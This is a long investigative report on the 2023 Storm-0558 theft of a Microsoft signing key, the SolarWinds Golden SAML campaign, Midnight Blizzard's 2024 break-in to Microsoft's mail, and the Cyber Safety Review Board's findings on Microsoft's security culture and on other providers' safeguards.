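Researchers who broke into managed services kept finding credentials that opened many customers' data at once. In 2023 a Chinese espionage group used a far more powerful credential, a stolen Microsoft signing key. The group could use it to read almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for companies and governments. A customer noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. More than three years later, nobody has publicly established how the group got the key.

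### What the spies read

Microsoft named the group Storm-0558 and has called it Antique Typhoon since August 2024. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) reports that the group works weekdays from roughly 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. China time. It usually targets American and European diplomats and legislators, and people connected with Taiwan or the Uyghurs.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the group entered mailboxes at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China; and Don Bacon, a congressman in the House Taiwan Caucus. The group also read mail at four foreign government bodies and three think tanks. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, where some of its targets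 were preparing for Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing that June. US officials said the group had not reached any classified systems, according to Fortune (2023).

These numbers are small for a key that could open almost any Exchange Online account. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of being noticed.

### Why a key from 2016 still worked

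Microsoft has two identity systems, each with its own signing keys. One handles consumers' personal accounts, such as Hotmail, and is more than 20 years old. The other, now called Entra ID, handles the accounts of companies and governments. Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 for the consumer system.

Providers limit the damage from an unnoticed theft by rotating their keys. They start signing with a new key, wait for the old tokens to expire, and then remove the old key from the list that services use to check signatures. After that, services reject any token signed with a stolen copy of the old key.

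Microsoft had automated key rotation in its enterprise system and intended to do the same in its consumer system. Meanwhile, its staff infrequently rotated the consumer keys by hand. After a manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It also had no automatic alert to warn the responsible teams about old keys.

Microsoft should have retired the 2016 key in March 2021. Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key* found that the certificate published with it expired on April 4 of that year. Microsoft left the key on its public list for another two years. It later described the key as "inactive", which was true only in that its own systems had stopped signing tokens with it. They still accepted tokens that anyone else signed with it. Any new token signed with the key had to be a forgery, so an alarm for such tokens would have exposed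 the group, but Microsoft had none.

### Why a consumer key opened government mail

The stolen consumer key should have opened only consumer accounts, but it also opened enterprise accounts. The problem goes back to September 2018, when Microsoft began publishing its consumer and enterprise keys in one shared list. Customers had asked for this because they wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account.

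An application that used the shared list had to check two things about each token:

1. A key on the list had signed it.
2. That key had authority over the kind of account named in the token.

Microsoft's documentation described the second check, but the software libraries it supplied to developers carried out only the first, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023).

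Microsoft's own mail developers switched the mail systems to the shared list in 2022. They wrongly assumed that the libraries did all the checking, so they did not add the second check themselves. Enterprise mail then accepted tokens signed with consumer keys, including a key that Microsoft had meant to retire in 2021.

To read an official's mail, the group forged a token in that person's name and signed it with the stolen key. Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's mail, accepted the forged token and supplied a genuine one for Exchange Online. Another design flaw let the group exchange that genuine token for a new one before it expired. The group then used scripts to download messages and attachments. Microsoft's identity system had no record of issuing the forged tokens because the group made them on its own computers.

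Microsoft does not know when the group realised that a consumer key would open enterprise mail. It suspects the group learned this by trial and error, and it found that the group had experimented in test tenants.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department paid for G5, a premium government licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailbox contents. The department's security team had dealt with suspicious mailbox access for three years and had used the log to learn which applications normally opened the department's mail. The team then wrote a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when access departed from that pattern.

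The team saw unusual activity on June 15, 2023, and several alerts from its Big Yellow Taxi rule the next day. It investigated even though the activity could have been innocent and the rule had raised false alarms before. It contacted Microsoft on June 16, the Friday before a holiday weekend. By Monday it had established that intruders had read six accounts, and it later found seven more.

In a joint advisory quoted in HealthITSecurity's *CISA Warns Critical Infrastructure of APT Actors Targeting Outlook Online*, CISA and the FBI said they knew of no log other than MailItemsAccessed that would have revealed the activity. CISA later reproduced the group's method of taking mail and concluded that it would inevitably have left traces in that log. But few if any of the other victims had bought the log, and the Board heard that few of the organisations that did have it examined it closely.

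The discovery therefore depended on a customer, the State Department, which deserves a good deal of credit for having paid extra for the log, built its own alarm and taken an ambiguous alert seriously. The episode is damning for Microsoft, since there is no sign that it would have found the intrusion soon on its own.

### Ten days to find the cause

Microsoft quickly recognised Storm-0558's servers, but it wrongly assumed that the spies were stealing genuine tokens from infected devices, as they had done before. On Microsoft's advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) spent two days collecting victims' devices, which turned out to be irrelevant.

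Microsoft's analysts then noticed that the tokens in use did not match any that the company had issued, and they suspected a stolen enterprise key. On June 26, ten days after the State Department's call, they discovered that the signatures came from a consumer key, and an overnight investigation began. Microsoft was slow to share its findings with CISA because it wanted to be surer of the cause first. CISA eventually approached Microsoft, which confirmed that it had seen CISA imitate the attack in a test account, so it could evidently detect the method once it knew what to look for.

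There are two versions of when Microsoft shut the group out. The Board says that Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24, but it also dates the discovery that the group was using the key to June 26. Microsoft gives a more plausible sequence:

- On June 26 it stopped the renewal of tokens through the design flaw.
- On June 27 it blocked tokens signed with the stolen key from enterprise mail.
- On June 29 it finished replacing the key.
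- On July 3 it blocked the remaining forged tokens for consumer accounts.

Archived copies of the public key list support the later dates, since the list still included the stolen key on June 27. The group soon tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, and on July 4 it shut down the last of its known servers for using the tokens.

The start date is less certain than the end date. Microsoft says the spying began on May 15, when the first of those servers appeared. But the Board heard that it might have begun earlier and gone unrecorded, because logs are normally kept for only 30 days. Thirty days before the State Department's call was May 17, two days after the supposed start. Other servers belonging to the group had been active since March. So May 15 may only be the earliest date for which Microsoft has evidence.

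### What the other victims could not check

Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that the department was a victim. Microsoft first said the group had taken data on June 21, but logs it supplied later showed access from June 6. Commerce wanted to examine Microsoft's internal logs and work out the damage for itself, but Microsoft gave it only some of them. Microsoft also switched on the premium log, but this recorded only activity from then on, and Microsoft had never collected the earlier records for customers without the licence.

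The British victims had no premium logs either, so the NCSC could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. Microsoft initially reported three affected British accounts but later found more. The Board could not say how many emails the group took from Britain.

During those weeks, Microsoft was most victims' only source on what the spies had read, and it had already been wrong about how they got in.

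Microsoft also had difficulty notifying individuals. It sent emails, text messages and pop-up alerts, but some recipients took them for spam. Congressman Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. The new password would not have stopped the group, because forged tokens work without one. A month later the FBI told him that someone had broken into his account. The FBI eventually contacted almost every owner of an affected personal account.

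### How far the key reached

On July 21, 2023, Wiz argued that the key could have opened much more than email, the target Microsoft had described. Its researchers compared archived copies of Microsoft's public key lists and found the key that had disappeared between June 27 and July 5. That key's digital fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. The researchers then looked up which other applications relied on the list that had contained it.

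Wiz concluded that the key could sign tokens for any application that accepted personal Microsoft accounts through the newer version of Microsoft's login system. These included SharePoint, Teams, OneDrive and other companies' websites with a "Login with Microsoft" button. An application that accepted both personal and work accounts might also have accepted forged tokens for work accounts, if its developers had omitted the check that Microsoft's mail team missed. Applications restricted to a single organisation were safe. Wiz estimated that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable.

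CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach* quotes Microsoft's reply that it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild". Microsoft later told the Board that it had analysed logs extensively and tracked the group directly, and was confident that the intrusion affected only Exchange Online. The Board accepted that the group could have used the key to access other applications if it had wanted to.

Wiz was describing what the key could do, and Microsoft was describing what it had seen, so both can be right. But Microsoft could not see every use of the key. An application run by another company can download Microsoft's public keys and check a token without telling Microsoft. If the group presented a forged token to such an application, the evidence would be in that company's logs, but Wiz found that most applications did not record which key had signed a token. Microsoft's assurance is therefore fairly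 strong for its own services but much weaker for its customers' applications.

A wider campaign is less likely because the group was known to focus on government mail, and each extra target would have increased its risk of discovery. But although nobody has reported a case, an intruder could also have used a forged login to create a separate password or back door in an application, which would have kept working after Microsoft cancelled the key.

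### How did the group get the key?

Microsoft found no sign of a break-in at the identity system itself. Its investigators drew up 46 possible explanations for the theft, including an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it and a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove that the theft had happened that way, that it could not happen that way again, and that Microsoft would now detect it.

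The most promising lead was an earlier intrusion. In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile networking company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login and let the device connect to its network. The group captured one of the engineer's tokens and reused it to pose as a Microsoft employee.

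The group had access to Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. It read internal documents and seemed to be looking for material on how Microsoft managed Azure and confirmed users' identities. But the signing keys were supposed to be kept in a separate production network, so this intrusion alone does not explain the theft.

In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the key could have crossed from one network to the other. When a program crashes, Windows can save a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, for engineers to study. A program that signs tokens has the key in its memory. Microsoft said it had found that the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and that a timing bug left the key in the dump. Scanning tools missed the key, and the dump then went to a debugging system on the corporate network, which the engineer's account could reach.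 Microsoft had not kept logs long enough to show the theft, but called this the "most probable mechanism".

Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* praised Microsoft's openness but said the post "raises as many questions as it answers". The post was also wrong. Microsoft had worked out that the key could technically have leaked in a crash dump, but it had never found a dump containing the key. It realised the mistake soon after publication and told the Board in November 2023, but at one point it called the errors "not material". When the Board asked whether it would correct them, Microsoft replied that discussing its plans would reveal privileged legal advice.

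Microsoft added a correction on March 12, 2024, six months after the original post and after repeated questions from the Board. It admitted that it had not found a dump containing the key. It added that the timing bug had affected only whether a dump could leave the secure system, not whether the dump contained the key. Microsoft had originally written that moving the dump was consistent with its standard procedure, but in the correction it wrote only that the rules had not prohibited the move.

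The errors mattered because the September post listed repairs as well as causes. In it, Microsoft told customers that it had fixed the bug that let the key into crash dumps, but by the corrected account the bug had not let the key in. Microsoft had repaired several weaknesses on a route that the thieves may never have used, while a customer who read the post would reasonably have concluded that it had found and closed the leak.

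Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that the key left the secure system through an operational error and that the group took it using the engineer's account. This is plausible, because the group was inside Microsoft at the right time and looking for the right kind of information. But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions. It links them mainly because it knows of no other time Storm-0558 entered its network. It could have missed one, since a customer had to tell it in 2023 that the group was reading customers' mail.

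### What has come out since

Microsoft was still investigating in September 2024, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) referred to the methods "that we suspect the actor used", so the company evidently still had no proof. The online summary of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes new protections for identities and keys but does not mention the theft. No public account has supplied the missing crash dump, a log of the theft, or a better explanation.

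The Board also considered it unresolved whether the spies had obtained other keys. There is some reason to think they had no other working key, because they turned to phishing as soon as the stolen one failed. Microsoft also cancelled every consumer signing key that was valid at the time and said that its enterprise keys were unaffected. The spies might have held back a second key while Microsoft was watching, but key rotation would make it less useful over time.

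By 2025 Microsoft had moved its signing keys into hardware modules that make them harder to copy, and it now rotates them automatically. These changes should help against most of the plausible ways the key could have been stolen, including from the crash dump. They would help less if the thief was an insider or controlled a machine allowed to use the key, as the intruder at DigiNotar did. Without knowing how the key was stolen, neither Microsoft nor its customers can be sure which kind of theft they need to prevent.

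## 2020 to 2024: Russian intelligence, SolarWinds and Microsoft's own mail

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, forged logins with keys stolen from Microsoft's customers, in a campaign known as SolarWinds. A Chinese group did much the same three years later with a key stolen from Microsoft itself. In late 2023 the SVR guessed the password of an old test account at Microsoft and went on to read executives' mail.

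### From a customer's network to Microsoft's cloud

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software manages computer networks. In 2019 the SVR broke in and tampered with the process that turns Orion's source code into finished updates. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a version with a back door between March and June 2020, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2021). The spies used only a small fraction of these back doors. They also got into some networks by other means, such as guessing passwords. The White House estimated that they compromised about 100 companies and nine US agencies.

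The attackers wanted credentials from those networks. In *Strengthening the Nation’s Cybersecurity*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2021), called the campaign "an identity attack" at its core.

Many organisations that move to the cloud keep their login system on their own servers. Microsoft's software for this is called Active Directory Federation Services, or AD FS. The organisation's AD FS server signs each employee's token, and the cloud provider, whether Microsoft or another company, checks the signature against a public key that the organisation has registered. Each organisation holds its own signing key, so a stolen key works only for that organisation.

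Within that one organisation, though, the thief can forge a token for any employee, with any level of access, from any computer. The forged token also gets past multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a prompt on a phone. AD FS did not replace the signing key automatically, so a stolen copy could keep working for a long time. *Golden SAML* (Reiner, 2017), a post for the security company CyberArk, named the technique after SAML, the standard these tokens follow. Reiner demonstrated the attack on AWS, so Microsoft's cloud was not the only one that would accept such forgeries.

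The security firm Mandiant lists the theft of these keys among five main ways the spies moved from victims' networks into Microsoft's cloud. According to CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, they then posed as an administrator, added their own credentials to applications the victim already used, and collected data in the application's name. A victim who replaced the stolen signing key would still have had to find those extra credentials.

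CISA advised customers to look for cloud logins that had no matching record on their AD FS server. But the standard licences kept cloud logs for only 90 days, and Smith estimated that the back doors had been open for six to nine months. Customers could buy a licence that kept logs for a year, but it did not restore logs that had already been deleted.

The security company FireEye, itself a victim, uncovered the campaign. In late 2020 it noticed an extra phone registered to approve logins, assigned almost 100 people to investigate, and eventually traced the break-in to its Orion server. Smith told the Senate that without FireEye's openness, Microsoft would probably still have been unaware of the campaign.

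Microsoft notified 60 customers that the spies had probably accessed their data, and Smith said that forged SAML tokens played a part in 15 percent of those cases, or about nine. The staff of Senator Ron Wyden told Reuters (2021) that one of the nine was the US Treasury, which lost emails from dozens of officials. Smith acknowledged that Microsoft could see only those victims whose data it hosted.

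### The warnings inside Microsoft

In June 2024 ProPublica reported that a Microsoft employee had warned about this weakness for years. Andrew Harris worked on a team that responded to break-ins at the company's most sensitive customers. He found the problem after investigating a 2016 attack on a technology company, and reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws need fixing. The center declined to act because, its staff argued, an attacker would first have to get into a server on the customer's premises, and this was the security boundary that mattered.

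Harris then went to the team that managed Microsoft's login products. He knew a proper fix would take time, so he proposed telling customers to turn off a feature that let employees reach both office servers and the cloud with a single login. By his account, a product manager agreed that the problem was serious but objected that a public warning would tip off attackers. The manager also worried that federal employees would no longer be able to reach the cloud with their mandatory smart cards. Microsoft was then competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars. Harris recalled the manager calling the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one".

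Harris tried again when Reiner's post appeared in November 2017, and again in 2018, when he and a colleague realised that a forged token would also bypass multi-factor authentication. In the meantime he persuaded the New York Police Department to turn off the feature. He left Microsoft in August 2020, four months before the SolarWinds news broke. After it broke, Microsoft advised customers to do what he had proposed three years earlier.

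Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It said its assessment of the issue "received multiple reviews and was aligned with the industry consensus". According to Miller (2024), in *TRANSCRIPT*, Smith appeared before a House committee on the day the story came out and said he had not yet had a chance to read it.

Much of the story depends on the memory of Harris, who now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor. But three former colleagues remembered him complaining at the time, a police official confirmed the meeting in New York, and Microsoft had a strong incentive to correct anything false. No official inquiry has tested his account, because the Cyber Safety Review Board, as ProPublica later reported, never investigated SolarWinds.

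Microsoft's claim about an industry consensus has some support. A CyberArk researcher recalled that specialists at other companies asked what the big deal was when the firm described Golden SAML to them. Reiner himself wrote that Golden SAML was not a vulnerability in AD FS or any other product, because the attacker must already have broken in. Smith likewise told Congress that the SolarWinds attackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product.

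That is defensible as a definition, but it doesn't answer Harris's complaint. Microsoft was selling its cloud as a safer place for data than a customer's own servers, but if a customer used AD FS, an attacker who broke into one of those servers could get into the cloud as well. Microsoft could have told these customers about the risk without calling it a vulnerability, and it could have built better detection of forged tokens before the attack. It added that detection afterwards, but only in a product that customers had to pay extra for.

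### Midnight Blizzard

In late November 2023 the SVR's hackers, whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, attacked Microsoft itself with a password spray, trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Smith had told the Senate in 2021 that Russian attackers had used this technique many times.

In January 2024, Microsoft published a technical explanation of how the attackers got from a guessed password to executives' mail. They kept the password spray small, with few guesses at a limited number of accounts, and sent it through home internet connections so that it would not stand out. One guess opened an account in an old test tenant, separate from the tenant where Microsoft's staff work. The account did not have multi-factor authentication, so the password was enough.

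The hackers used this account to take over an old test application that had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate tenant, though breaking into a test tenant should have gained them very little. Cloud applications can have their own permissions, which they use without any employee being logged in. The hackers created several new applications, along with a user account in the corporate tenant to approve them. They then used the old application to give the new ones a role that allows access to Exchange Online mailboxes.

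The hackers used this role to read the mail of senior leaders and of staff in the cybersecurity and legal departments, among others. Microsoft said the mailboxes were a "very small percentage" of the total. At first the hackers looked for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard.

Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, six or seven weeks after it began. That was too late to protect the mail, but Microsoft found the intruders itself, which it had failed to do in 2023. Microsoft (2024) announced the attack on January 19 and said there was no evidence that the hackers had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. In a regulatory filing that day, Microsoft (2024) said the incident had not materially affected its operations.

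On March 8, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had used information from the stolen mail to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. It had seen the evidence "in recent weeks", so its January statement may have been accurate at the time. In that case, the hackers got into new systems after Microsoft had discovered the intrusion and started to shut them out. Otherwise, they were already in those systems in January and Microsoft had missed them.

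It was also the second time these hackers had read Microsoft's source code. During the SolarWinds campaign, they had seen code its programs use to authenticate users, according to Lincoln Daily News' *SolarWinds, Microsoft, FireEye, CrowdStrike defend actions in major hack* (2021). Smith said then that this was not a significant concern, because Microsoft lets all its employees view source code and does not rely on keeping it secret.

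### Secrets in the stolen mail

The stolen mail included some of the passwords and other secrets that customers had emailed to Microsoft. The best-documented case is the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Its officials told Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick (2024), in *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up*, that in about January 2024 the hackers used one set of stolen credentials to log in to a test environment for one second, probably to see whether the credentials worked. *Russian hackers infiltrate Veterans Affairs via Microsoft account* (Perez, 2024) reports that the account was on Azure Government, which supplies the department with storage and databases.

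The department did not learn of the breach until March, so Russian intelligence had a working login for perhaps two months without the department knowing. The department then changed its credentials, and found no sign that the hackers had taken other credentials or sensitive mail.

The Peace Corps and the US Agency for Global Media also received warnings, and the breach exposed more than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities. In late June, more than five months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft was still notifying customers whose correspondence the hackers had taken, Rappler reported.

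CISA responded with an emergency directive, which federal civilian agencies must obey. CISA's *ED 24-02* called the theft "a grave and unacceptable risk to agencies". Agencies that knew or suspected that the hackers had their credentials had to:

- replace those credentials immediately;
- by April 30, reset credentials in the associated applications and shut down any applications they no longer needed;
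- by the same date, search their login and token records for signs of misuse.

Every agency whose mail the hackers stole also had until April 30 to work out what it had written to the compromised Microsoft accounts and what harm could follow. Agencies had to report their progress on April 8 and May 1, and then weekly until they had dealt with any compromised credentials.

Microsoft promised to identify the stolen messages that contained secrets, but the agencies had to go through their correspondence and repair the damage. CISA (2024) made the directive public on April 11 and warned that organisations outside the government might also be affected, though it had no power to order them to act. CISA closed the directive in January 2026 after deciding that it had achieved its objectives, according to HSToday.

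### Why a break-in at the office endangers cloud customers

The two intrusions into Microsoft had different causes. The Chinese group's stolen key worked because of flaws at the core of the cloud's identity system, which kept accepting an old key and let a consumer key open enterprise mail. Midnight Blizzard exploited only lapses that could occur at any large company: a guessable password, no multi-factor authentication, and an old application with far too much access. Microsoft said its current policies would have required multi-factor authentication if the same team had set up the test tenant in 2024, but it had evidently not applied those policies to the existing tenant. In 2021 Smith had criticised federal agencies for neglecting multi-factor authentication and giving accounts more access than they needed.

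The flaws in the identity system were more dangerous to customers than Midnight Blizzard's theft of Microsoft's mail. They let the Chinese group open almost any Exchange Online mailbox, however careful its owner had been. As far as anyone has reported, Midnight Blizzard could enter a customer's systems only where it had found or guessed a working credential, so a customer that never emailed secrets to Microsoft, or changed them soon afterwards, was much safer.

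Besides passwords, a provider's office mail contains messages from its security staff about which attackers they are following and how. Those messages would help the attackers avoid detection when they go after customers. Internal documents can also show how the cloud's defences work, and the Chinese group apparently looked for such documents in 2021.

Attackers can also reach a provider's most valuable secrets through its office network, as they did at RSA and DigiNotar and perhaps in the theft of Microsoft's signing key. Customers can stop emailing passwords to their provider, but they can't inspect how well it separates its office network from its cloud. In March 2024 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that Midnight Blizzard had compromised the systems it hosts for customers, who could not verify this themselves.

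## 2024: the Cyber Safety Review Board's findings

Microsoft's customers had no way to check what the company told them about either intrusion. In August 2023 the US government assigned the case of the stolen signing key to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could at least question Microsoft on their behalf. The Board reported in April 2024 that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also questioned Microsoft's main rivals and concluded that they had safeguards Microsoft lacked.

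### An inquiry without subpoenas

The Biden administration created the Board by executive order in 2021. Security specialists had long wanted a counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates American air crashes, but the new Board was weaker. Congress funds the crash investigators, while the new Board sat inside the Department of Homeland Security and had no full-time staff or dedicated budget, ProPublica reported. The president, the homeland security secretary or the director of CISA normally had to assign its cases, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). The department dismissed all the Board's members in January 2025, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

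The Board could not compel anyone to give evidence. Its chair, Robert Silvers, said in a podcast interview (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024, *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report*) that some companies had refused to help with an earlier review. Microsoft cooperated fully with this one.

The Cyber Safety Review Board took briefings and documents from 20 organisations, including the State and Commerce Departments, the FBI, Britain's NCSC, and Wiz, which had worked out how much the stolen key could access. This let the Board compare Microsoft's account of its own conduct with those of victims and investigators. It learned from the Commerce Department, for example, that Microsoft had publicly named the department as a victim without warning it first.

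### Seven grounds

The Board gave seven reasons for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate:

1. A series of avoidable errors let the spies in.
2. Microsoft did not notice that someone had its signing key until a customer reported odd activity.
3. Other providers had safeguards that Microsoft did not.
4. In 2021 Microsoft let a compromised laptop from a newly acquired company onto its network.
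5. It took months to correct a public statement that it knew was wrong.
6. Russian intelligence broke into its corporate mail soon afterwards.
7. Its products are so widely used that it has to meet the highest standards.

Most of these are findings of fact, and Microsoft supplied or admitted much of the evidence for them. "Avoidable" is a judgement, but a well-supported one, because Microsoft already replaced the keys of its enterprise login system automatically and so clearly knew how to avoid leaving a key from 2016 in service. The Russian break-in is also a fact, though the Board did not investigate it. The wide use of Microsoft's products is a reason to care about a poor culture but is not evidence of one.

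The Board inferred Microsoft's culture from the company's decisions. Its best evidence is that, after the outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys by hand and did not make automating the process a priority. Any company might overlook a missing check in its mail software, but leaving a known risk open for two years suggests that other work came first. The Board published no figures on security spending and no internal messages in which managers weighed security against sales. ProPublica's story about Andrew Harris, published two months after the Board's report, supports its judgement by describing that kind of choice in a different part of Microsoft.

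Rob Joyce, a Board member who was then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, called Microsoft's decisions to give security a low priority "a root cause" of the intrusion (Joyce, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). Those decisions explain why the stolen key still worked and why Microsoft missed the forgeries, but they may not explain the theft itself, since nobody knows how it happened.

### What other providers did differently

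The Board listed safeguards that could have stopped the spies, limited what they reached or exposed them sooner. It said each safeguard was already in use at at least one major provider, but it rarely named the provider.

| Safeguard | Provider named | How it works | Likely effect in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful tokens | Google | The provider records every token it issues and rejects any token not on record | Stops the forged tokens |
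| Automatic key rotation | Google | The provider replaces keys often, for example monthly | Stops the use of a key from 2016 |
| Signing keys derived for requests | AWS | The customer signs each request with a key calculated from its own secret | Leaves no general-purpose pass to forge |
| Key pair per customer | Oracle | Each customer's requests carry a signature from its own key | Limits one stolen key to one customer |
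| Common software for checking tokens | None | Every service applies the same checks | Limits the key to consumer accounts |
| Isolated key storage | None | Keys stay in separate, hardened systems | May prevent the theft |
| Bound tokens | None | A token works only for one session or request | Does little against forged tokens |
| Private marks in tokens | None | The provider hides its own data in genuine tokens | Raises an alarm if the forger omits the mark |
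| Linkable tokens | None | Logs connect all tokens that come from one login | Helps victims trace the spies |

Google's stateful tokens address the theft most directly, because a forged token is rejected even if its signature is valid. But looking up each token takes time, and the database has to be available whenever anyone opens their mail. The Board also noted that this method does not work for other companies' applications that rely on the provider's login system, so it would have protected Exchange Online but not the outside applications that Wiz was concerned about.

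AWS requires a separate signature for each command sent to its cloud, rather than accepting a general-purpose pass. It gives each user or role a secret, which the customer's software combines with the date, region and service to calculate a key for signing commands. Someone who intercepts a signed command can at most repeat it, and cannot change "read this file" into "read every file". But to check these signatures, AWS's own systems must hold the secrets or keys derived from them. The Board did not describe how AWS protects those systems.

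In Oracle's arrangement, the customer signs requests with a private key and Oracle checks them with the matching public key. If only the customer holds the private key, a thief cannot steal it from Oracle but can still steal it from the customer, as the SVR did with its victims' AD FS keys in the SolarWinds campaign. With per-customer keys, a thief has to steal from each customer separately, which is an improvement, but customers bear more of the burden of protecting the keys.

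These examples are not fully comparable. Signed requests suit programs and administrators that send commands to a cloud, but an employee who opens her mail in a browser usually needs a token or cookie. The Board did not explain how AWS and Oracle protect browser logins.

The Board wrote that every safeguard on its list would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion. This is doubtful for bound tokens, because a thief with the signing key could probably forge a token bound to their own session. The Board's own example of a benefit is that investigators would not have wasted time looking for stolen tokens. Bound tokens might have helped more in 2021, when the same group captured an engineer's token and reused it to enter Microsoft's network. If the group obtained the key that way, as Microsoft suspects, making the token useless elsewhere could have prevented the key's theft.

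### Recommendations

Microsoft had not kept the logs that might have shown how the key was stolen. The Board recommended that providers log all access to their signing keys and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. It suggested ten years or more for some valuable records. The two-year minimum might have been too short even in this case. The certificate published with the stolen key expired in April 2021, so a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them in April 2023, two months before the State Department noticed the spies.

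The Board wanted providers to stop charging customers extra for basic security logs. It also wanted them to record every access to a customer's business data, including their own, and to keep those records for at least six months where the customer could see them. Every victim would then have had the kind of log that the State Department had paid for, though smaller organisations might still have struggled to analyse it.

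On disclosure, the Board asked providers to:

- report suspected attacks by foreign states to the US government, even where no law requires it;
- tell customers what they do not yet know, as well as what they do;
- correct significant errors promptly;
- list all flaws in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software vulnerabilities, including those that customers do not need to fix.

The last of these would matter most to anyone comparing providers, whose lists of known flaws are otherwise incomplete.

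The Board also proposed that CISA check every year which safeguards the major providers use, and publish the results. Companies would not have to take part, but CISA would name those that refused. Silvers told Pell and colleagues that this would give providers a powerful incentive to cooperate and improve. That is plausible, since few companies would want their customers to see that they had refused. The Board did not specify how CISA would test the companies' answers.

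### Microsoft's answer

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified to Congress about the findings on June 13, 2024. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025). Smith accepted responsibility for "each and every finding", apologised to those affected, and said Microsoft would carry out all 16 recommendations that applied to it.

Smith was less contrite about some details. When Representative Bennie Thompson pointed out that the State Department had found the intrusion, Smith replied, "That's the way it should work", arguing that no single organisation can see everything. Thompson answered that it was "not our job to find the culprits". Smith's argument is weak for this attack, though it holds for many others, because only Microsoft could compare the tokens in use with the tokens it had issued. The State Department caught the spies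 only through a log that most victims lacked.

Smith said the late correction was what surprised him most in the report. His staff had told him that the change in Microsoft's theory gave customers nothing they could act on. Representative Clay Higgins rejected this explanation, and Smith said he had raised the same objection inside the company. Smith later conceded that Microsoft had updated the post "at least one time too few". He also said he wished Microsoft had moved faster on the issue of charging for logs, and explained that it had focused on the cost of keeping them.

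Smith added in his written testimony that attackers had targeted Microsoft's network more than 80 million times in 18 months, and that two attacks, by China and Russia, had succeeded. He called this defence successful but "not good enough". The success rate is a poor measure of the risk to customers, because one of the two attacks gave the spies access to almost any Exchange Online mailbox.

His main criticism of the Board was that it included people who worked for Microsoft's competitors, which he called "probably a mistake". But the Board's usual deputy chair, Google security executive Heather Adkins, stood aside from this review because Google competes with Microsoft. Three other members also stood aside. CISA said that government ethics lawyers had found no conflict of interest among the 12 who remained. Eight of the 12 were federal officials, and the others came from a bank, Verizon,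 a security non-profit and a policy organisation.

The recusals resolve most of Smith's objection, but not every concern about independence. Dmitri Alperovitch, who replaced Adkins as deputy chair, had co-founded CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft in security software. CISA, the FBI and the NSA gave evidence to the Board and had officials on it. These connections give little reason to doubt the facts about Microsoft, which the company accepted.

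Smith's acceptance is weaker support for the comparison with other providers. He told the committee he did not believe the Board had shown Microsoft what its competitors said about their own security, though he said he could be wrong. If he was right, Microsoft accepted the comparison without seeing the evidence for it. Microsoft also had strong commercial reasons not to argue with an official inquiry, since it supplied an estimated 85 percent of the federal government's productivity software.

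### How good was the comparison?

The Board's footnotes show that it based its descriptions of Google's, AWS's and Oracle's safeguards on meetings with each company. It cites the meeting with Google and an anonymous source for its broader claim that other providers responded to Operation Aurora by securing their login systems. It does not describe inspecting the rivals' systems or trying to break into them. Silvers said the Board had asked about security practices that were not public, so outsiders could not have corrected an overly favorable answer.

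The Board studied Microsoft after a breach, when victims and investigators could identify what had gone wrong. It asked the other companies how their systems were supposed to work. Microsoft might have given a reassuring answer in 2022. Its documentation described the check that its mail software omitted, it kept its signing keys in a separate network, and it planned to automate the replacement of its consumer keys. The dangerous problems were where what Microsoft's staff had built differed from the design, and an interview about design can easily miss such differences. The Board wrote that Google replaced keys automatically only "where possible" and used stateful tokens "as much as possible", but did not say how much of Google's systems the exceptions covered.

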